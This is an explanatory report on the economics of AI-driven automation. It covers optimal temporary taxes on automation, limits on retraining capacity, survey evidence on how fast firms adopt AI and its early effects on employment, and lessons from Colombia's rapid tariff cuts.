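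As an example, take the routine-jobs numbers and suppose that half of the displaced workers have moved. Suppose also that the machines have reached their final cost, nobody saves or borrows, utility is −1/c, and everyone gets an equal share of the tax revenue. At the best tax, the three factors for disrupted islands are about 0.65, 0.35 and 0.55, which multiply to 0.13. The other islands add 0.06, because machines raise wages there and those workers need the money less, so the best tax is about 18 percent. If only a tenth of the displaced workers had yet to move, it would be between 6 and 7 percent, even though their incomes would be further below the average.

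A tax that props up wages on a disrupted island also weakens workers' incentive to leave. Lehr and Restrepo show that this matters little at first, because few workers expect to have moved by then whatever they do. It matters more later, because higher pay on the island in year 15 makes it less urgent to leave sooner. If workers respond to incentives, the government should therefore phase the tax out faster. In some versions of the model, it should even subsidise the technology by 2020 to reward those who left.

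### The cost of slowing progress instead

The same example shows why it matters whether a government slows adoption or progress. In the table, slower progress means machines cost 10 percent more to build. Employers then face the same price for machines as under a 10 percent tax, and wages are the same too.

| Policy | Income on disrupted islands | Income elsewhere | Average income | Average utility, −1/c |
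|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.741 | 1.120 | 1.067 | −0.957 |
| 10% tax on machines | 0.836 | 1.102 | 1.065 | −0.948 |
| 18% tax on machines | 0.908 | 1.087 | 1.062 | −0.946 |
| Slower progress, same wages as the 10% tax | 0.815 | 1.081 | 1.044 | −0.967 |

The 10 percent tax lowers average income by less than 0.2 percent, because it discourages only the least useful machines and households get the revenue back. Under slower progress, firms use up 10 percent more resources on every machine they buy, and average income falls by 2.2 percent. Compared with no intervention, displaced workers are still better off, but other workers lose so much that average utility falls.

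Economists call the first kind of loss second-order because it grows with the square of the tax. Halving the tax to 5 percent cuts the loss to about a quarter. The loss from slower progress is first-order, so halving the slowdown only halves it. In this model, a small enough tax therefore always raises welfare if displaced workers are worse off than others, but a small slowdown of progress may not.

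Lehr and Restrepo tested this on US data by letting the technology advance at half its actual pace towards the same final level. Welfare fell by the equivalent of 0.42 percent of consumption, even with no automation tax. Faster progress is more likely to raise welfare without intervention if displaced workers consume nearly as much as everyone else, if workers move quickly, and if the technology improves slowly at first. An AI transition that began with a sudden jump in capability and left people stuck for decades would meet none of these conditions, so slowing the technology could raise welfare. Even then, a government able to tax adoption would do better to use the tax.

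### American routine jobs, 1985 to 2007

Lehr and Restrepo's application to routine work covers clerical, sales, production, and transport and handling jobs, which made up 37.5 percent of American employment in 1985. Using survey data that follow individuals over time, they find that the pay of people in these jobs grew 16 percent less by 2007 than that of comparable workers. This shortfall was about 70 percent as large as the fall in the relative pay of the jobs themselves. Most people would have escaped the fall if they had moved easily, so the 70 percent figure implies that few did. A reallocation rate of 2.7 percent a year fits the data.

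At that rate, it takes almost 26 years for half of the displaced workers to move. The model also replaces 2 percent of workers each year with new entrants, who start in unaffected jobs, and this shortens the time to about 15 years.

Without a tax, automating routine work raises the welfare of unaffected workers by 8 percent and lowers that of disrupted workers by 1 to 3 percent. The size of the loss depends on whether people can borrow and whether they share the risk of being stuck for a long time. The best tax is 7.5 to 10 percent over 1985–1995, then falls to 1 percent by 2020 in the scenario with the fastest phase-out. The starting rate is as high as 16 percent in some scenarios. With the tax, disrupted workers gain as much as 1 percent instead of losing.

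The tax takes only 1 to 2 percentage points off unaffected workers' 8 percent gain, but these workers make up 72 percent of the total. If everyone's percentage change counts equally, their losses roughly cancel out the gains of 2 to 4 points for the 28 percent who are disrupted. The case for the tax therefore depends on giving more weight to people with lower consumption, as a utilitarian function does when utility is curved. Lehr and Restrepo set the curvature at 2, and with a lower value the best tax would be lower.

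A loss of 1 to 3 percent also looks small next to the 12 percent fall in disrupted workers' incomes between 1985 and 2000. This is partly because the model treats each household as a dynasty that cares as much about the next generation as about itself, so the higher wages of a clerk's children partly offset the clerk's lost wages. Someone who counted only their own working life would report a larger loss and probably want a higher tax.

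If households can save, the best policy keeps automation out of the affected jobs altogether for about five years. This is equivalent to announcing the technology and committing to deploy it gradually from the sixth year. Workers use the time to save and look for other jobs. Delay does little harm at this stage because the machines are still only slightly better than people.

The data cover a technology that spread over two decades. If the machines had reached their final cost in five years, almost 80 percent of affected workers would still have been in their old jobs at that point, compared with 37 percent after 21 years. Under the formula, a faster shock of the same size would justify a higher peak tax. Lehr and Restrepo leave out queues for retraining, and including these queues would strengthen the case for going slowly. They reach similar conclusions when they apply the formula to Chinese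 imports and Colombian tariffs.

### Why broad transfers do not replace the tax

Transfers aimed only at people in the disrupted jobs would make the tax unnecessary, but most programmes cannot target them. Income tax, unemployment insurance and basic income depend on what people earn or whether they work, and someone may earn little because a machine took over their job or because they chose to work less. Lehr and Restrepo represent all such programmes with a single rate R, the share of any income loss that taxes and benefits replace.

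A higher R weakens the case for taxing automation in two ways. Displaced workers' consumption falls less, so the gap in marginal utility is smaller, and they keep only 1 − R of each dollar the tax adds to their wages. But a higher R also makes everyone work less. In the calibrated model, this drawback is so large that the government should raise R by only about one percentage point in response to automation, and the best automation tax hardly changes. If R starts at 17 percent, roughly the insurance that American taxes and benefits already provide, the best automation tax is lower and ends sooner but is still above zero.

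The tax is still worth using alongside the transfers because it is better targeted. It raises pay only in jobs that machines can do, so nobody can qualify for help by working less. This advantage is greatest when a technology affects a minority of workers. In the routine-jobs case, a broad programme that reaches the 28 percent who need help also lowers work incentives for the 72 percent who don't. If AI displaced most workers, the same programme would mostly reach people who need help, and the tax would add less.

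### Workers who cannot borrow

So far the reason for the tax has been distributional. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason that, in its model, holds even for a government that does not care about equality. A displaced worker's income falls at first, then partly recovers when the worker finds a new job. The worker would like to borrow against that recovery, but lenders rarely allow it. Firms, meanwhile, decide how much to automate by discounting future profits at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who are not short of money.

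Consider a worker who consumes 70 now, expects to consume 90 in ten years, and cannot borrow. With log utility and a personal discount rate of 4 percent, a dollar in ten years is worth 52 cents to this worker today. A firm that discounts at 2 percent values it at 82 cents. Suppose an investment in automation costs the worker a dollar today and yields 1.50 dollars in ten years. The firm values the return at 1.23 dollars and goes ahead. Even if the worker received the full 1.50 dollars as wages, they would value it at only 78 cents today and would turn the investment down.

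Many such decisions together produce too much automation too early. Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government can almost always make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else by taxing automation and limiting how many displaced workers enter the unaffected occupations. The limit protects the wages of workers already there. To separate this argument from concern about equality, they also weight people so that the government gains nothing from permanently moving income from one group to another. A tax on automation is still the best policy under these weights.

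A fuller version of the model is calibrated to the United States from 1980, when about 56 percent of workers had routine jobs. Ten percent of workers initially change occupation each year, and those who move permanently lose 18 percent of their productivity. The model already includes a progressive income tax and unemployment benefits that replace 40 percent of lost pay. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy stretches this to 22 years with a tax that starts at roughly 5 percent, rises to between 6.5 and 7 percent over a decade, and reaches about zero in year 25.

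The welfare gain is small, at 0.20 percent of consumption overall. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. This version has no limit on entry into other occupations, so it is not a Pareto improvement. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi put the gain at 4 percent, twenty times the published figure. The estimate barely changes when they vary how easily workers move or how well one occupation can substitute for another. It rises when workers have less cash on hand, and when the wage gap opens faster than it did in the data, as it probably would with AI.

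Beraja and Zorzi also estimate the cost of using wage supplements to help displaced workers as much as the tax would. The supplements would come to about $19,000 per displaced worker in present value, or $1.1 trillion in total, compared with a 2022 budget of $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance. They conclude that transfers would be a costly substitute for the tax. But the trade programme is too small to be a useful comparison. The $1.1 trillion is about 16 percent of one year's total earnings (107 million workers earning $65,000 on average), and it would be spread over a transition that lasts decades. Identifying who should receive the supplements would probably be harder than funding them.

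### How high and for how long

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which people choose between routine and non-routine work when they are young and keep that occupation until they retire. The government sees what each person earns but not which type of worker they are. If it is generous to people on routine incomes, non-routine workers can cut their hours to earn the same amount and collect the same benefits. A robot tax makes this less tempting by narrowing the wage gap, so the government can do more for routine workers.

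The best tax is 5.1 percent in the first decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the second and 0.6 percent in the third. It then drops to zero, because everyone who chose routine work before automation has retired. Younger people can still choose, so the government offers future routine workers less to encourage them to choose non-routine work.

This plan is hard to keep to because by 2048 there will be a new group of routine workers who can no longer change occupation, and the government will be tempted to tax robots again on their behalf. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the government can commit to not doing so. If young people expect it to give in, more of them will choose routine work, and the temporary tax could become permanent. An end date written into law would help, though a later legislature could change it.

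*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) addresses a different kind of inequality, among many kinds of households that differ permanently. It combines a flat tax on the technology with an income tax of any shape. In this framework, the robot tax is meant to narrow lasting wage differences, so it has no natural end date. The tax is also low. MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?* reports the paper's estimate as 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, given current American income taxes.

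Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as automation deepens, even as inequality rises. Lehr and Restrepo's formula, which builds on theirs, shows how this can happen. In it, the tax depends on how much one more machine would change wages, relative to firms' total spending on machines. When that spending is large, a tax distorts a lot of spending for each dollar it moves to workers.

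| Model | Best tax on automation | Why it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | 7.5–10% in the first decade, then declining | Displaced workers have moved or retired |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, up to 7% after ten years, near zero by year 25 | Displaced workers no longer need to borrow |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% in successive decades, then zero | Older routine workers have retired |
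| Costinot and Werning | 1–3.7% | No end date, because the inequality is permanent |

The tax rate differs between models mainly because they differ in how badly off displaced workers are and how much the income tax already helps them. In the first three models, the tax should last for decades because its duration depends on how long people take to change jobs or retire.

### What counts as automation

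These taxes are meant to be added to an otherwise neutral tax system, but the US system is not neutral. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxes labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and software and equipment at about 5 percent since the 2017 reforms. Firms therefore replace workers with machines in some tasks where the machines would not be cheaper without this tax difference. If all other taxes stayed the same, the best automation tax would be about 10 percent, and it would be permanent. Beraja and Zorzi suggest that governments could start by temporarily reducing existing subsidies for automation, as South Korea has done by cutting a tax credit.

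A tax on all capital is a poor substitute for a tax on automation. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models workers and entrepreneurs, and finds that workers do best if the government lowers capital taxes during an automation transition, though they gain only 0.7 percent, against 21.6 percent for entrepreneurs. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that more capital in tasks machines already do makes the economy richer without displacing anyone, while capital that takes over a new task displaces the people who did it. The best limited reform in their model raises the automation tax to 12.9 percent and cuts the general tax on capital.

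AI makes this distinction hard to apply. An industrial robot or an automated checkout has an obvious purpose, but a company can use the same language model to help its accountants or to replace them. Beraja and Zorzi accept that it could be hard to identify which algorithms displace labour. A tax on computing power would fall on both uses. In Anthropic's modest scenario for 2030, only half of AI use automates work, so much of the tax would fall on tools that raise workers' productivity. In the extreme scenario, 90 percent of AI use automates work, so the tax would fall mostly on automation.

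Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* separates supporters of the tax who want to slow AI down from those who want to raise revenue once wages no longer provide it. These aims conflict over time, because a tax meant to ease a transition should fall as AI spreads, while one meant to replace taxes on wages has to raise more. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, criticises what he sees as a growing cross-party consensus for new taxes on AI.

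The main economic objection to such taxes is that they reduce productivity. Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) argues that living standards depend on innovation and compares the taxes to holding back the tide. The models suggest that a low, temporary tax would cause only a small loss, since firms would forgo only the least useful applications, and only for a time. The objection is stronger against a high or permanent tax, or one that reduces AI developers' research budgets, an effect these models leave out.

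### If no jobs are left to move to

All the arguments for a temporary tax assume that some work will not be automated. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, displaced workers must have unaffected islands to move to. If AI could do the work of every island more cheaply than people, displaced workers could not escape by changing jobs, and the number of stuck workers would not shrink over time. The result that the tax should fall to zero would then no longer hold.

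The model would also break down. Suppose one unit of the final good buys machines that do the work of 1.35 people on every island. Those machines could produce 1.35 units of the final good, which would buy more machines, and output would grow without limit. Something else, such as land or energy, would have to be scarce, and its owners would gain instead of workers in other jobs. If everyone owned an equal share, there would be no gap in marginal utility and no distributional reason to slow adoption. Concentrated ownership would make the gap permanent and call for lasting redistribution. Broad transfers would no longer be badly targeted, since nearly everyone would need them.

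The tax would also stop being a small distortion. Wages on a disrupted island equal the cost of the machine including tax, so if a machine cost 1 percent of the old wage, keeping pay at even half its old level would take a tax of 4,900 percent. A low tax would still cause little distortion, but it would do almost nothing for workers. Similarly, according to an abstract for the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues, if the existing tax system also pays everyone a flat rebate, robots should be taxed only while automation is partial.

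The borrowing argument fails for a different reason. Beraja and Zorzi show that displaced workers run into borrowing limits only if they expect their incomes to recover. People who know they will never earn their old wage again have no higher future income to borrow against, so they discount the future much as firms do. Automation would then not be inefficient on these grounds, though it could still be unfair. The argument is also weaker for the office workers whom language models affect first, because they tend to have higher incomes and can borrow more easily.

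Two results hold even if displaced workers have no other jobs to move to. First, within these models, a government that can tax adoption has no reason to want slower progress. Second, advance notice is valuable, because people who expect to lose their wages for good have even more reason to save than people who expect a few bad years. A delay of the kind that Lehr and Restrepo find for households that can save would give people time to build up savings, and would sacrifice the least output before AI is much better than the workers it replaces.

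## Adoption over four years or fifteen when retraining places are limited

Lehr and Restrepo assume that displaced workers find new work at the same yearly rate however many others are looking. If instructors, courses and credentials are scarce, workers displaced in large numbers have to queue for retraining, and some will give up. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati models this queue in *Too fast to adjust*. He fixes the amount of work that is eventually automated and varies only how long automation takes, so any difference in outcomes comes from speed.

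### How the queue forms

In the model, AI eventually automates 35 percent of all work, and a tenth of that has already happened at the start. Adoption then follows an S-curve:

da/dt = κ·a·(1 − a)

Here a is the share of the eventual automation that has taken place, and κ sets the speed of adoption. Adoption is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again near the end. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.39/κ years, which is 14.6 years at κ = 0.30 and 4.4 years at κ = 1.

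The share of the workforce that loses work each year is 0.35·κ·a·(1 − a). Both paths displace 31.5 percent of the workforce in total, but this yearly share peaks at 2.6 percent after about seven years on the slow path and at 8.75 percent after about two years on the fast path.

Displaced workers then have to retrain before they can take up other work. The number who succeed each year is

M = Z·(1 − e^(−hU/Z))

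where U is the number of people waiting, Z is the most the system can handle in a year, and h is the yearly rate at which people would get through if there were no queue. American training records suggest a value of 1.26 for h, so retraining and finding a job takes about nine and a half months without congestion. Nobody has measured Z. The reference case sets it at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, equal to the peak flow on the slow path.

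At that capacity, a worker takes about 15 months to get through retraining when 2 percent of the workforce is waiting, and almost four years when 10 percent is. If nobody gave up, placing all the displaced workers would take at least 12 years, even if firms had displaced them within five.

### Waiting or leaving the labour force

Workers waiting for a retraining place occasionally get the chance to leave the labour force with support, such as disability insurance or, for older people, retirement. They leave if this is worth more to them than staying in the queue. Faster adoption makes staying less attractive because the longer queue delays their next wage, and because people who finish retraining enter their new occupations in a bunch, which lowers pay there.

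Levy Yeyati calibrates the slow path so that 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently. That figure comes from a January 2024 American survey, in which the rate was 4 percent for displaced workers under 35 and 18 percent for those aged 55 to 67. The survey recorded each person's status only once, so some of those who had left may have gone back to work later. He estimates how strongly people respond to a longer wait from evidence that extended unemployment benefits kept more Americans in the labour force after the 2008 financial crisis.

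The 8.0 percent is therefore an input. The model predicts that exits rise to 26.0 percent of displaced workers if adoption takes 4.4 years. As a share of the whole workforce, that is an increase from about 2.5 to 8.2 percent.

### What the faster path has to deliver

Both paths end at the same level of productivity, so the fast path's only benefit is getting there sooner. At the model's discount rate of 4 percent, the time saved is worth about four and a half years of the full gain. But on the fast path more people leave the labour force, and those who stay in the retraining queue wait longer. Someone who leaves gives up earnings worth about 13 years of average pay. The break-even gain is the productivity increase at which the benefit of the fast path equals these added losses.

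If only market output counts, AI has to raise labour productivity by 12.0 percent between the start and full adoption for the fast path to match the slow one. Of this, 8.1 points offset the additional exits and 3.8 offset the additional waiting. The welfare measure also counts the free time of people who have left work, valued at 58 percent of the earnings they gave up. This cuts the exit component to 3.4 points and the break-even gain to 7.2 percent. If AI raises productivity by less than that, the slow path produces more welfare.

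OECD estimates imply a ten-year productivity gain of between 4.1 and 9.4 percent, so either path could be better. The 32 percent GDP gain in the extreme Anthropic scenario would easily justify the fast path, although part of it comes from additional capital, whose cost the model would subtract. But more capable AI can also raise the break-even gain in welfare, which would be 9.9 percent if AI eventually automated 45 percent of work instead of 35.

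| Capacity (share of workforce per year) | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% (reference) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The break-even gain rises at first as capacity shrinks, because the same acceleration creates a longer queue. At half the reference capacity, faster adoption raises exits from 24.4 to 45.3 percent. With even less capacity, so many people give up even when adoption is slow that faster adoption drives out fewer others, and the break-even gain falls. On either path, workers are worse off at the bottom of the table than at the top. The break-even gain is lower there only because slowing adoption protects fewer of them.

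### The cost to everyone else in the queue

Each person who joins the queue makes others wait longer. At the peak of the slow path, one additional displacement costs other workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, in addition to the 1.22 years the displaced worker loses in their own transition. Five years later, the cost to others is 0.46 years. Discounting alone would have reduced it to about 1.06, so most of the fall comes from less congestion in the queue. Doubling retraining capacity cuts the cost to others at the peak to 0.31 years, and halving it raises the cost to 1.85.

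A firm that replaces a worker at the peak bears neither the worker's loss nor the cost to others in the retraining queue. Waiting five years would save them a combined 1.29 years of earnings, but the firm will replace the worker now for any gain at all. Severance pay that covered the worker's own loss would close only about a third of the gap, because the firm would still ignore the cost to everyone else in the queue. An automation tax that rose and fell with congestion could close the rest.

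### Building capacity before displacement peaks

If capacity is twice the reference level from the start, the break-even gain in welfare falls from 7.2 to 3.4 percent, and the fast path is justified even on the OECD's lower estimate. If capacity instead grows by 5 percent a year, the break-even gain falls only to 6.5 percent, because capacity has grown by about 12 percent when displacement peaks on the fast path, compared with 44 percent at the peak on the slow path.

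Growth in retraining capacity during the transition can even strengthen the case for a slower path. If adoption speeds up from 4.4 years to 2.2, the break-even gain is 11.0 percent with fixed capacity and 12.2 percent with growing capacity, because the slower path has more time to benefit from the added places. A government that expects rapid adoption therefore needs most of the places ready before it begins. If it delays adoption instead, it gains much more by adding places in the meantime than by keeping capacity fixed.

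The reference capacity would mean placing more than four million Americans a year. The main federal retraining programme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, trained 37,119 dislocated workers in its 2024 programme year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most people who lose a job find another without such training, but an expansion on the necessary scale would still take years. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) also recommends starting early with employment programmes, labour-market data and payment systems, partly because later, larger policies would depend on them.

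Governments may get some warning. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9 percent of American firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption in June matched those plans. But six months is too short to train instructors and set up courses.

### Assumptions that move the threshold

Some of the model's simplifications make the fast path look worse than it is. The model counts free time as a benefit for people who have left the labour force, but not for people waiting for retraining. It also doesn't reduce a person's remaining working life as they wait, so it can overstate what someone loses by leaving the labour force after a long wait.

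The model is also partial-equilibrium. It adds the productivity gain separately and does not let it raise demand for workers in the occupations that displaced workers move into. Its equations imply that pay in those occupations eventually falls by about 22 percent on the slow path and 18 percent on the fast one, because fewer people enter them on the fast path. In Lehr and Restrepo's routine-jobs example, by contrast, pay outside the disrupted jobs rises by 12 percent. Higher pay there would persuade more people to stay in the queue, though those who still left would give up more.

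Other simplifications favour speed. Paying for disability benefits and early pensions causes no economic loss in the model, and a dollar lost by a displaced worker counts the same as a dollar gained by anyone else. The 7.2 percent threshold is therefore close to a Kaldor-Hicks test. A planner who gave twice as much weight to displaced workers' losses would need a gain of 14.4 percent. If free time were worth 30 percent of lost earnings instead of 58, the threshold would be 9.5 percent even without the extra weight.

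### How fast firms are adopting AI

Surveys of firms give a rough idea of which path is more realistic. On an S-curve, ln(a/(1 − a)) rises by κ each year, so two observations are enough to estimate the speed. For the United States, the best source is a Census Bureau survey that runs every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives its early figures, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) has the recent national totals, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the results by firm size. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) collects official figures for the European Union and the OECD.

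| Firms using AI | Start | End | Implied κ | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, to produce goods or services | 3.7%, September 2023 | about 10%, late 2025 | 0.5 | 8 |
| US, in any business function | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 | 0.5 | 9 |
| US, 250 or more employees, any function | about 30%, February 2026 | about 41%, October 2026 | 0.7 | 6 |
| European Union | 13.5%, 2024 | 20.0%, 2025 | 0.5 | 9 |
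| OECD | 8.7%, 2023 | 20.2%, 2025 | 0.5 | 9 |

These estimates lie between the two speeds in the model. At κ = 0.5, displacement would peak at about 4.4 percent of the workforce a year, well above the reference capacity. The calculation assumes that every firm eventually uses AI. If only 60 percent ever did, the recent American figures would imply adoption over about seven years.

Adoption speeds also change over time. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) estimates a speed of only 0.25 for business adoption of AI in general between 2017 and 2025, although the curve fits the data poorly. It assumes 0.85 for AI agents in the first group it models. Speeds also differ between industries. Among America's largest listed companies, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds very rapid adoption in technology and slow but accelerating adoption elsewhere. Programmers could therefore face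 a long queue for retraining while the national average still looked manageable.

However, these surveys count a firm as soon as it uses AI for anything, while *a* in the model measures how much work machines have taken over. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

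The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years. The slow path would displace 4 percent of the workforce in its first three years, and the fast path 21 percent. The comparison is imperfect because a firm can replace some workers while hiring others, and the forecasts predate most of the growth in adoption during 2026. Even so, the executives expected a slower transition than either of the model's paths. They also expected a productivity gain of only 1.4 percent. If AI never added more than that, slower adoption would be better at every level of capacity in the table.

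### Employment in exposed occupations

Payroll records for millions of Americans show no widespread job losses from AI up to June 2026. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. The main cause is reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

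It is less clear how much of this gap is due to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. The payroll study itself reports that some of the trends began before generative AI and that the gap shrinks when it controls for education. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to either earlier summers or other groups. White-collar employment is 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

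A weak job market lengthens the queue for retraining, whatever caused the weakness. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people there take longer to find work, while they lose jobs no faster than before. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, find that workers in highly exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the overall fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment, while less exposed workers account for roughly half.

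The model starts with an empty queue, but the first people AI displaces in large numbers would compete with many who are already struggling to find work. But if employers keep cutting jobs mainly by not hiring, more of the burden will fall on young people, who seldom leave the labour force for good. The model's exit rate, which is an average over all ages, would then be too high, although a young person who did leave would lose many more years of earnings.

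### Whether retraining works for exposed workers

Levy Yeyati counts retraining as successful if a person completes a course and has a job two quarters after leaving the programme. In the model, that person then works in an occupation that AI does not automate. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, find that such moves are uncommon. They examined 23 million periods of participation in the federal programme between 2017 and 2023. Among people with recorded jobs before and after the programme, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. Many of them could lose their jobs to automation again and rejoin the queue for retraining.

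But only about 5 percent of the participants received any training, and the rest mostly got job-search help. Jacobs and Canedy also measure exposure by how routine a job is, which is a poor guide to whether language models can do it. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. It compares people who trained with similar people who received only job-search help, and it measures exposure to AI directly. For workers from highly exposed occupations, training added about $900 a quarter to earnings before 2020 and $2,900 a quarter in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving to less exposed occupations, as the model requires.

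These results are encouraging about the value of training, but they provide little evidence about people leaving the workforce. An earlier version of the study included only people with earnings in every quarter it examined, so it left out anyone who gave up looking for work. In that version, Hyman and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from the years when employers were shortest of staff.

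This finding weakens the case for relying on training places alone. In a large displacement wave, many people would finish courses just as employers had plenty of applicants. The main shortage could then be of vacancies rather than training places, in which case more courses would do little good. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, proposes using revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, which would add vacancies directly.

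It also strengthens the case for retraining people before displacement peaks, while employers still need them. Apprenticeships had the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's data but made up only 2 percent of the programme's training in 2023–24, and a government can expand them only if firms will take people on. Clerical and administrative staff are an obvious group to start with. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates that 3.3 million Americans, 2.5 percent of the workers studied, are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, and finds that most of them do this kind of work. At the reference capacity, the system could place a group of that size in about a year if it started before the queue formed.

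## Speed and order in trade opening and post-communist reform

Governments have had to choose between fast and gradual change before, when they opened protected industries to foreign competition and when they replaced central planning with markets. Cheap imported shirts affect a shirt factory's workers much as a shirt-making machine would, because both limit what the factory can pay them. Trade reforms therefore offer evidence on how quickly displaced workers move to other jobs and how much a slower path would have helped them. Post-communist reforms are also useful because governments were changing the rules of a whole economy without knowing what the result would be.

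### Colombia's two-year opening

Before 1990, tariffs and other barriers added about 75 percent to the price of manufactured imports in Colombia. By 1992, President César Gaviria's government had cut this to 25 percent in most industries. The government had first planned a gradual reform, but it worried that firms would not restructure in response and that a political shift could stop it halfway. Lehr and Restrepo put the two-year cut in effective tariffs at 37.5 percent in their introduction and at 45 percentage points in their detailed account. Imports rose from 10 percent of GDP in 1989 to 15 percent in 1993.

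Goldberg and Pavcnik (2005), in *Trade, wages, and the political economy of trade protection*, used eight rounds of a household survey between 1984 and 1998 to measure what happened to pay. For each industry they calculated a wage premium, the part of pay not explained by workers' education, age, occupation and other characteristics. They followed the same industries over time to separate the effect of tariffs from lasting differences between industries, and found that a 50-percentage-point tariff cut lowered the wage premium by about 6 percent. Comparisons within a single year do not separate the two, and they show workers in highly protected factories earning less than similar workers in other factories. Because the government was aiming for a uniform tariff of 13 percent, the deepest cuts fell on industries such as clothing and wood products, which employed many unskilled workers.

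Few workers seem to have changed industry in response to the tariff cuts. Each industry's share of employment barely changed, and Goldberg and Pavcnik found no link between those shares and the cuts. The order of the reforms may be part of the reason. At the end of the 1980s, dismissing a worker cost about six months' wages, which made employers cautious about hiring. The government loosened the rules on dismissal in 1990, just as it was cutting tariffs, so workers had no time to benefit from an easier job market before the imports arrived.

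Lehr and Restrepo infer that only 3 percent of displaced workers moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, it would take 23 years for half of them to move. But they chose 3 percent because it reproduces the fall in wage premiums, and they have no data that follow individual Colombians. Goldberg and Pavcnik offer another explanation for that fall, which is that firms behind high tariffs can charge high prices and share some of the profit with their workers. This extra pay disappears with the tariff, however easily workers can move. If lost profits explain part of the fall, workers were more mobile than Lehr and Restrepo assume. The estimated effect is also about half as large when Goldberg and Pavcnik compare wages six or eight years apart instead of two, so some of the loss may have been short-lived.

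### How fast the tariffs should have fallen

Lehr and Restrepo treat the tariffs that remained after the reform as the right long-run level and calculate how fast the government should have removed the rest. Cutting tariffs from 75 to 25 percent closes a price gap of 40 percent, since 1.75/1.25 = 1.40. On the best path, the government closes most of this gap as quickly as it actually did, until 6 to 14 percent is left, and then removes the remainder slowly. In 2000, ten years into the reform, tariffs are still at a quarter of their initial level.

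The fast start makes sense because the waste from a tariff, like that from an automation tax, grows roughly with its square. If each point of tariff reduces imports by the same amount, lowering a tariff from 40 to 10 percent eliminates about 94 percent of the waste. The last ten points cause little waste but still support the pay of people who have not yet moved. They also matter more politically because, under the same assumption about imports, removing them shifts about five times as much income between people per dollar gained as removing the first thirty. Rodrik finds in *The Rush to Free Trade in the Developing World* that trade reform typically shifts five dollars of income for every dollar of net gain.

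For routine jobs, by contrast, the best policy could begin with about five years of delay, because the early machines were barely better than people. Foreign goods were already much cheaper than Colombian ones in 1990, so waiting would have given up large gains. If an AI system is already far better than human workers when a government considers delaying it, the situation would be closer to the Colombian case.

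The actual speed of Colombia's reform would have been right only if displaced workers had moved at a rate of 20 percent a year, enough for half to move in three and a half years. This threshold assumes that households can borrow and share the risk of being stuck, an assumption that already favours faster reform. Adding a safety net like the American one justifies only slightly faster reform.

Even so, going slower would have achieved little. Under the actual reform, displaced workers, who made up 3.4 percent of the workforce, lost 10 to 12 percent of lifetime consumption, while everyone else gained 2.4 percent. A gradual reform would have reduced the displaced workers' loss by 1 to 2 percentage points and everyone else's gain by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Because the other workers outnumber the displaced by 28 to one, the gradual reform does more harm than good if every percentage point counts equally.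 As with the automation tax, the argument for it depends on giving extra weight to the losers.

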